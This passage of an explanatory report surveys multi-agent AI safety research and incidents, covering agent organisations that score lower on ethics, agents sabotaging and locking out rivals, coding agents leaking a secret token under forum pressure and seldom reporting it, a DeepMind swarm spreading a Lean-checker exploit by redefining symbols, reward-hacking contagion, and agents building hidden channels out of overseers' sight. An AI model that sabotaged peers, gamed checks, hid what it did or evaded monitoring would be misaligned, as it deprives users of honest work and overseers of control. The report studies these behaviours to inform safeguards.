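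In another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give a simpler example as an illustration outside the formal model. Two countries use AI systems to respond to cyber threats. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a reliable promise to wait would let both countries get 6. Such a promise would not help the advertising agents, because agent 1 would launch even if it knew that agent 2 was going to wait.

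### Organisations that score higher and behave worse

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, tested groups of language models of the kind a company might use. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1.

In ten of the 12 tasks, the organisation was a consultancy that had to write a proposal for a client. Its managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one specialist wrote the final document. Each task was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one task, a regional bank wanted to increase its market share and profits. The same goal had led the lender Countrywide Financial to discriminate against some borrowers. To keep the comparison fair,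 the researchers gave the single agent the list of roles and told it to imagine a discussion among them.

A language model scored each proposal for business value, using criteria from consulting competitions, and for ethics, using criteria based on Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The ethics score therefore measures how well a proposal follows the developer's rules.

The other two tasks were for a software team with a project manager and several programmers. One was to build a program that chooses 50 news articles to recommend and attracts as many views as possible. False stories in the collection it chose from tended to get more views. The other was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases. The researchers ran the finished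 programs on new data and counted the false stories they recommended and the sepsis cases they missed.

On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than organisations did, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap came from refusals, which received a perfect ethics score and were more common when an agent worked alone. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a task about increasing painkiller sales, for example, single agents scored 5.16 and organisations 3.42.

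Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the model gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were not experts in ethics, and their scores for individual proposals agreed only moderately with the model's, but they also rated single agents higher overall.

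The results changed with Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

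With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and organisations almost vanished in two settings and did not change in the third. A developer could not have predicted this by testing single agents. On the consultancy tasks, a single Opus 4.5 agent scored only about 0.07 higher for ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent, but an organisation of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.50 higher than an organisation of Opus 4.1 agents. This is the best evidence so far that groups need their own safety tests.

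The organisations scored higher on business, but Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, so a system that gives less weight to ethics will tend to score higher. Where the ethics gap closed, the business advantage nearly disappeared. The study therefore doesn't show that organisations are better at business when profit and ethics don't conflict.

The gap also depends on the developer. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, but OpenAI's models mostly did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation. GPT-5-mini got better business results alone, because its agents often failed to send emails in the right format.

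### How an organisation loses its scruples

Based on the transcripts, Shen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that splitting a task among agents also splits up the moral question. Single agents had to consider the whole proposal, and they always reasoned about its ethics. In the organisations, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but an agent with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, usually did it without raising any. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a rule against sensational headlines. The software teams mostly left such safeguards out.

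The second explanation is that agents with scruples did not influence the others. In the consultancies, agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the colleagues who had sent them. If ten agents each independently have a 70 per cent chance of refusing a task, all ten will refuse only about 3 per cent of the time, so an organisation that carries on with whoever is willing will nearly always produce a proposal, even though a single agent would usually refuse. Under Drexler's arrangement, in which one objector can stop a plan, the same group would nearly always refuse.

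The programmers had a formal system of review, but it did little good. One agent planned to favour false stories and asked a colleague to approve the plan. The colleague approved it, although its own program was more balanced. Shen and colleagues compare this to the diffusion of responsibility in human groups, where each person assumes somebody else will deal with a problem. They report that simply adding more review did not close the gap.

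These explanations fit the transcripts but need a direct test. Researchers could repeat the ethical requirements in every agent's instructions, or prevent agents from dropping a colleague from the discussion, and see whether the gap shrinks. The organisation's structure seems to matter less, since changing the hierarchy or the contact lists made little difference across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents.

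### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The organisations in that study at least shared a goal. Anthropic tested what happens when people give agents reasonable instructions that can't all be carried out. It gave three copies of a model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different new programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model. It had seen similar behaviour among agents in real use.

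With every model, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, and their methods became more aggressive over time. Some disguised their sabotage as another agent's work. No agent had a bad instruction, and testing agents individually could not have revealed the problem, because an agent working alone would have had nobody to fight.

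Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to settle the matter. The remaining runs never reached a settlement. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

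In many of the truces, agents realised that the others simply had different instructions. They apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly."

Anthropic rejects the conclusion that the figure for Mythos 5 shows better models are more peaceful. Agents running Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview often locked out their rivals before making peace. A more capable agent can use force sooner and more effectively, and a later truce doesn't help a customer whose service has already failed. Anthropic thinks peace depends on whether a model considers what the others are trying to do and is willing to stop and ask a person when instructions conflict. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating. Better models may acquire these habits, which are separate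 from the ability to rewrite a program.

A truce can also let users down when agents settle a question that belongs to their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. It won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks.

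Training an agent to stand up to its rivals can make such conflicts worse. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to that training together with training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training of Opus 4.8.

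### How bad behaviour spreads

In Shen and colleagues' organisations, the way agents combined their work could produce a bad result without changing any of the agents. Agents can also change each other, if one persuades another to behave badly and the second persuades a third.

A simple epidemic model shows when this becomes dangerous. If each misbehaving agent sends messages to 40 others, and each message has a 2 per cent chance of converting its reader, each agent converts 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about five agents. With 60 readers per agent, each converts 1.2 others, and the behaviour can spread through much of the group. A filter that removed half of the harmful messages would reduce that figure to 0.6. An AI model that is safe in a small group can therefore be unsafe in one where each agent messages more of the others.

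This may help to explain why Papadopoulos and colleagues found such spread easy to limit for now. A filter only has to catch enough messages to keep each agent from converting more than one other, but it has to recognise a message to catch it. Anderson warns about subliminal associations, which Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied. Text that carries them influences a model's behaviour without openly expressing the idea it passes on, so a filter may not recognise it.

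AE Studio, an American company, tested a more direct kind of influence and reported the results in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping an access token secret. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but to join, an agent had to reveal the token and run an unknown script. Agents revealed the token in 15 per cent of 181 runs and ran the script in 24 per cent. With an ordinary forum, they revealed the token in 2 per cent of runs and never ran the script.

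Pressure to succeed made agents more likely to run the script. When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34 per cent ran it, compared with 19 per cent of agents given no such warning.

The agents rarely volunteered what they had done. Of the 43 that gave away the token, only 8 told their users without prompting, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 in the script case, 15 told their users unprompted and 109 admitted it when asked. At the reported rates, 181 runs would produce fewer cases than this, so the totals probably include other runs. The results suggest that users can learn a good deal by asking an agent what it did.

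The 15 per cent figure is also an average across models that differed widely. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, two cheap models, accounted for much of the leaked information. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 runs, although a model that complied in 5 per cent of runs would still have about an 8 per cent chance of doing the same.

It is less clear that peer pressure caused the leaks. The forum offered the answer to a hard problem in exchange for a secret, and an agent might have made the same trade with a single stranger. Repeating the test with one agent in the forum would show how much the other 23 contributed. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes a follow-up in which the instructions didn't mention the forum. In 49 runs, 59 per cent of agents signed up, but only three revealed the token and five ran the script. Most of these agents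 were willing to seek help from strangers but not to give up a secret for it.

### Where groups behaved as well or better

None of these experiments found a group that clearly behaved better than a single agent on the same model. Opus 4.5 came closest, with organisations that were almost as ethical as its single agents on the consultancy and sepsis tasks. They also scored at least as high for ethics as a single Opus 4.1 agent in all three settings. A company that replaced one older agent with a team of newer ones might therefore see no decline in conduct, although a single newer agent would have done better than the team on the news task.

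Groups can also limit the influence of one bad member. In the teams that Pappu and colleagues studied, compromise limited a saboteur's influence, but it also weakened the influence of experts. An agent that objects to an unethical plan is in the same position as those experts, so a team that resists sabotage this way may also be hard to correct.

In theory, being in a group can make an agent more willing to defer. In the advertising game, an agent that works alone and expects 0.6 from its campaign is too confident to wait for approval. But if the two campaigns would compete for the same customers and lose 0.2 as a result, the agent expects to add only 0.4 once the other campaign has launched, so it prefers to ask the manager.

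## Can rules and open channels contain the harm?

Testing agents one at a time doesn't guarantee that a group of them will be safe. Safety also depends on the group's rules and on who can see what its members are doing. In 2026, Google DeepMind ran a group of agents with a written rule against cheating and shared channels that all of them could use. Some agents broke the rule within about an hour, and others used the channels to protest.

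### A hundred agents and a faulty checker

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* came out on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. The Next Web reports in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* that the study's six researchers wanted to see how agents collaborate and had not planned to study cheating. They asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean. Some were easy, and others were conjectures that nobody has proved.

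The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library. When the checker accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and closed that problem to the other agents. The agents' instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the checker would detect any attempt to get around it.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly proved 37 of the statements. Then one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the checker. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in a file, but a simpler program had to check that the statement was still the one the researchers had set. That program compared the wording and blocked four commands, but it didn't stop agents from redefining the symbols.

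Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file first redefines "prime" to mean any whole number, the statement becomes trivial, since 10, for instance, is 1 plus 9. Lean will correctly accept a very short proof, although the wording of the conjecture hasn't changed.

Prover-theta saved the trick in its notes. Other agents came across the false proofs while searching the library for good techniques, worked out the method and copied it into their own notes. Some passed it on in private messages. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

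Nine agents used the trick without hesitation, and another five used it after first holding back. One agent wrote that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", because it had seen others cheat without being penalised. Honest agents also kept losing problems to cheats that took a fraction of the effort, and could never win them back.

Another 24 agents objected, although nobody had asked them to police the group. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how prover-beta lost a difficult problem, looked in the library and found the redefined symbols. It warned other agents privately, filed bug reports and stopped working. Prover-rho tested the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. Others wanted the organisers to take away the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until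 the run ended.

Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 opposed it, which is encouraging, but nobody knows what the 62 that never noticed would have done. The counts also make the division between cheats and objectors look clearer than it was. Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, his newsletter on AI research, that some of the agents that cheated also proposed repairs to the checker.

This was one unplanned case without a control group. According to The Next Web, the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But repeating the same set-up can't show whether the library, the race to finish first or the empty threat caused most of the cheating. To find out, researchers would have to compare groups that differed in only one of these.

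### Would forbidding communication be safer?

The DeepMind researchers think it would be less safe. They argue that agents without legitimate channels will build hidden ones, so designers should offer attractive channels that people can monitor and audit. Honest agents can then use the same channels to expose cheating. The researchers also recommend graduated penalties and rules that agents help to make, two of Ostrom's principles for shared resources.

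Agents have repeatedly built channels where developers intended none. The message board behind the attack on Hugging Face is the best-known example. Clark describes an earlier case, from mid-June 2026, in which OpenAI agents were allowed to read the web but not write to it. They managed to post on an obscure German wiki, where outside researchers later found about 18,000 of their messages. The agents asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Britain's AI Security Institute reported something similar about Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson, instances of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents from other test runs.

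These incidents show that isolation is hard to achieve. Agents that want to conceal something still have a reason to talk elsewhere, so the incidents don't show that an official channel would have prevented the hidden channels. A direct test would give an official channel to half of a set of groups and count how many groups in each half built a hidden one.

The DeepMind agents may have discussed cheating openly only because nobody punished them for it. If overseers had read the board and disqualified the first few cheaters, the others might have moved to a channel the overseers couldn't see. Agents may also collude through a channel that everyone can read, as Anthropic's sellers did through the public price list.

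Monitoring a channel also helps only if somebody reads the messages in time. The DeepMind researchers read their agents' complaints too late to stop the cheating. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. In both cases, a person reading a sample of the messages every ten minutes would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

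Agents may also respond to monitoring in unexpected ways. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams of three agents programming tasks that no honest program could pass. One task was to write a leap-year calculator, but a faulty test treated 1900 as a leap year. The instructions told agents not to discuss their tasks in the team chat, and half of the teams also learned that a human auditor would read the chat. Those teams broke the rule about twice as often as the others.

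Some agents may have been writing for the auditor's benefit, for example by mentioning the faulty test where a person would see it. If so, the extra messages were useful and the rule against them was the problem. Still, the result shows that developers can't assume agents will say less about forbidden subjects when they know they are being monitored.

### How an open record spreads a cheat

Agents discovered the fraud through DeepMind's open library, but they also learned from the library how to commit it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the controlled comparisons that the DeepMind case lacks. In its 17 experiments, 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI models, had to write programs for problems with one faulty test, which only a forbidden trick could pass. Honest agents could report the test or submit correct code that failed it.

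When agents running the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. Teams shared a record of each member's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results from several experiments.

| What agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
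| A cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no verdict and the same warning | 20% |

Agents seem to treat the system's acceptance of code as permission to cheat. They often cited it in their reasoning, and it could encourage cheating even before anyone had cheated. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and had not been told this. The statement only described how the system worked, and the rule against cheating still applied. The instructions in the DeepMind run also forbade cheating, but the checker kept rewarding it.

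A third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that was almost always marked as rejected, so permission can't explain their behavior. The record also contained working code that passed the faulty test, which no honest program could pass. Reviewers who reject a cheat but leave it in a shared record therefore still show other agents how to do it. Removing the code and posting a short warning about the test would probably work better.

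Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no agent's work received a verdict. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for those without one.

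When 64 planted honest agents posted warnings, only 12 per cent of agents were cheating after the same number of rounds. The honest agents made up a quarter of the network, about the same share as the objectors in DeepMind's group. But DeepMind's objectors were warning others about a trick the checker had already accepted, and in Vaid's experiments warnings were least effective in that situation. The DeepMind agents also had less than half an hour.

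The cheating in these networks stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. In another experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. Replacing exposed agents may therefore help contain an outbreak, though it would work less well if the old agents had saved a full description of the trick, as prover-theta did.

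Ozer and colleagues found much weaker effects. In their teams, a fourth agent followed a script and either admitted cheating, said it had reported its faulty test, or stayed silent. When it stayed silent, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 66.2 per cent when it admitted cheating and 55.7 per cent when it said it had reported the test.

This difference is to be expected, because Vaid's agents saw code that solved their own problem, whereas Ozer's agents read only a sentence about someone else's. Many of Ozer's agents also ran models that nearly always or never cheated, so a teammate could hardly change their behavior. The honest example still had a larger effect than the dishonest one, which supports letting agents see that others have reported a problem.

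A channel can let overseers read everything immediately while agents wait for new work to pass a further check. If DeepMind had held each proof out of its library for an hour, the false ones couldn't have spread there during those 27 minutes. But agents could still have shared the trick in messages, and honest agents would have had to wait before building on each other's proofs. Objectors would also have discovered the fraud later, unless a few agents had early access to check the proofs.

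### Giving agents the power to punish

The DeepMind agents that objected could complain, but Kumari notes that they had no way to remove a false proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. Lewis Hammond, first author on the 2025 report about multi-agent risks, has suggested that agents should be able to cut off a rule-breaker's access.

Without a penalty for cheating, honest agents can lose out to those that cheat. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) compare the agents to a fleet of 100 fishing boats that receives a warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, and the ten that ignore the warning return with a full catch. The captains who turned back have less reason to do so next time. Some of DeepMind's agents faced the same choice and started cheating after losing to agents that were already cheating.

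However, an agent that can cut off a cheat can also cut off an honest rival. When Anthropic gave agents incompatible programming tasks, they locked one another out. Each thought the others were obstructing it, so each could have justified a penalty. An agent with a forbidden plan would have good reason to silence anyone who might report it.

Requiring several accusers to suspend an agent would help in some groups. If the DeepMind run had required 15, the 14 cheats could not have suspended anyone by themselves, while the 24 objectors could have. But the objectors would have needed time to find each other, and the rule would have failed if a few more agents had started cheating. In the Hugging Face incident, nearly all the active agents joined the attack, so a vote would have let them expel the one that refused.

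Basing a penalty on evidence would be safer than basing it on how many agents support it. Prover-rho had a test file showing that the checker accepted a false proof, and another program could have run that file and confirmed the result. An agent could therefore be allowed to pause a problem whenever it supplied a demonstration like this, no matter how many others agreed. A pause does less damage than an expulsion because a person can quickly undo it. But few kinds of misconduct are so easy to demonstrate. No test file can settle whether an agent misled a customer or used more than its fair share of a budget.

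Designers can also make cheating harder. Several agents in the DeepMind run suggested checking the meaning of the final theorem in a separate environment, which would have exposed the redefined symbols. The researchers don't think such repairs are enough, because agents can search for new flaws faster than people can fix them.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that relying on secure test environments is a "losing battle". She expects agents to become much more capable within six months and to keep looking for holes if their motives don't change. This is a good argument against relying only on repairing holes. But DeepMind's checker was weak, and a better one would have stopped all 34 false proofs from passing by this method.

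### Other safeguards and the evidence for them

Developers could test models in groups as well as singly before release. Anderson found in August 2026 that this was rare. The only examples he knew of in developers' system cards were Vending Bench Arena, the competition between agents that run businesses, and some basic tests of group ability for Claude Opus 5. Tests of ability can't show how a group will behave when it has a chance to cheat.

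CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often individual models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and 75 to 78 per cent for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. These scores may help a company choose a model, but they don't measure what happens once other agents can see that one agent has cheated successfully. In Vaid's first experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated alone but nearly always cheated after seeing a cheat accepted.

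Vaid recommends showing models the graded work of other agents during safety evaluations. A tester could write this record in advance instead of running a large group of agents. In one such evaluation, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases after seeing an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one good result doesn't establish that a model, or its developer's models in general, will resist copying cheats in other settings.

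Having models from different families check each other's work is easier to introduce, and Anderson recommends it for monitors, but it can still fail for simple technical reasons. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that searched for mathematical proofs and had a Gemini, a GPT and a Claude model check them. In one example, an agent claimed that its proof solved the problem. The Gemini and GPT checkers rightly rejected the proof, but the Claude checker returned only a technical error, which the system recorded as a third rejection.

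Treating an error as a rejection prevents an unchecked proof from getting through. But the record made it look as if three models had judged the proof when only two had. Correct proofs can also be rejected. If each checker breaks down 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and all three must approve, breakdowns alone will cause the system to reject 27 per cent of correct proofs. Recording a breakdown separately and rerunning the check would avoid both problems.

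Much less evidence supports lasting identities and reputations. DeepMind's agents had names, so objectors could say who had cheated, but the cheats faced no consequences for a bad reputation. It can also be hard to establish who did something. Anderson reports that some Mythos 5 instances used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. An account's record could then combine the work of several agents, and blocking the account might punish the wrong one. A trial of reputation would have to let agents refuse to work with known cheats, then measure whether cheating fell and how often honest agents were wrongly refused.

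Training agents to stop and ask has more support, since Luo and colleagues trained a model out of colluding, at least in the game they used. The systems that agents work in must also reward stopping to ask. In Vaid's shared record, honest code appeared as rejected because it failed a faulty test. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail, 14 per cent cheated without having seen anyone else cheat, while none of the agents with an empty record did. Giving credit for reporting a faulty test would remove part of this pressure.

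Training agents to work together could make the harm worse if it leads them to defer too readily to a group. Anderson warns that rewarding each agent for its own contribution would also cause problems, because agents could gain by taking credit for others' work or by hiding their work so that no one else could claim it. Agents would then have reasons not to put useful or honest information in a shared channel, even if it were open to all of them.

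Outside investigation is the only one of these safeguards that people have used after a major real incident, the Hugging Face attack, and the resulting account is incomplete. The investigators say in their report (METR, 2026) that their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant communication and activity. Cotra also told Axios that they had no way to confirm that the AI model they relied on, which had taken part in the attack, hadn't deceived them.

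Investigators also need to know that an incident has happened. Outsiders could study the messages on the German wiki because anyone could read them. They couldn't have found a message board inside OpenAI's systems unless the company disclosed it or someone leaked it. Voluntary investigations therefore reveal most about companies willing to be scrutinized.

### What developers and institutes have adopted

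After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). More than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, also signed an open letter warning that the world has limited time to prepare for attacks that use AI. The letter is about defending against cyberattacks, so it doesn't address how companies should govern groups of their own agents.

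After outside researchers described the German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged the incident and said it was working on a framework for when and how to disclose cases of misalignment. Such a framework could help outside investigators much more if it required OpenAI to report incidents promptly, including those that stayed within its own systems. It would help them less if OpenAI could decide case by case what to disclose.

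The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool for agent tests in general that searches the records of its past evaluations for cheating. If the tool examines one record at a time, it could miss a harmful job split among several agents. Anderson sees this weakness in every current monitoring method he knows of. A natural next step would be to compare records from agents that ran at the same time, since a phrase or file that turned up in hundreds of supposedly separate runs would suggest a shared channel.

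These measures are mostly voluntary for each developer. A company that holds back shared work for checking, pays for models from several families and invites investigators will usually be slower and spend more than one that doesn't. Cotra wants companies, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards and enforce them uniformly, so that careful developers don't lose out to careless ones.
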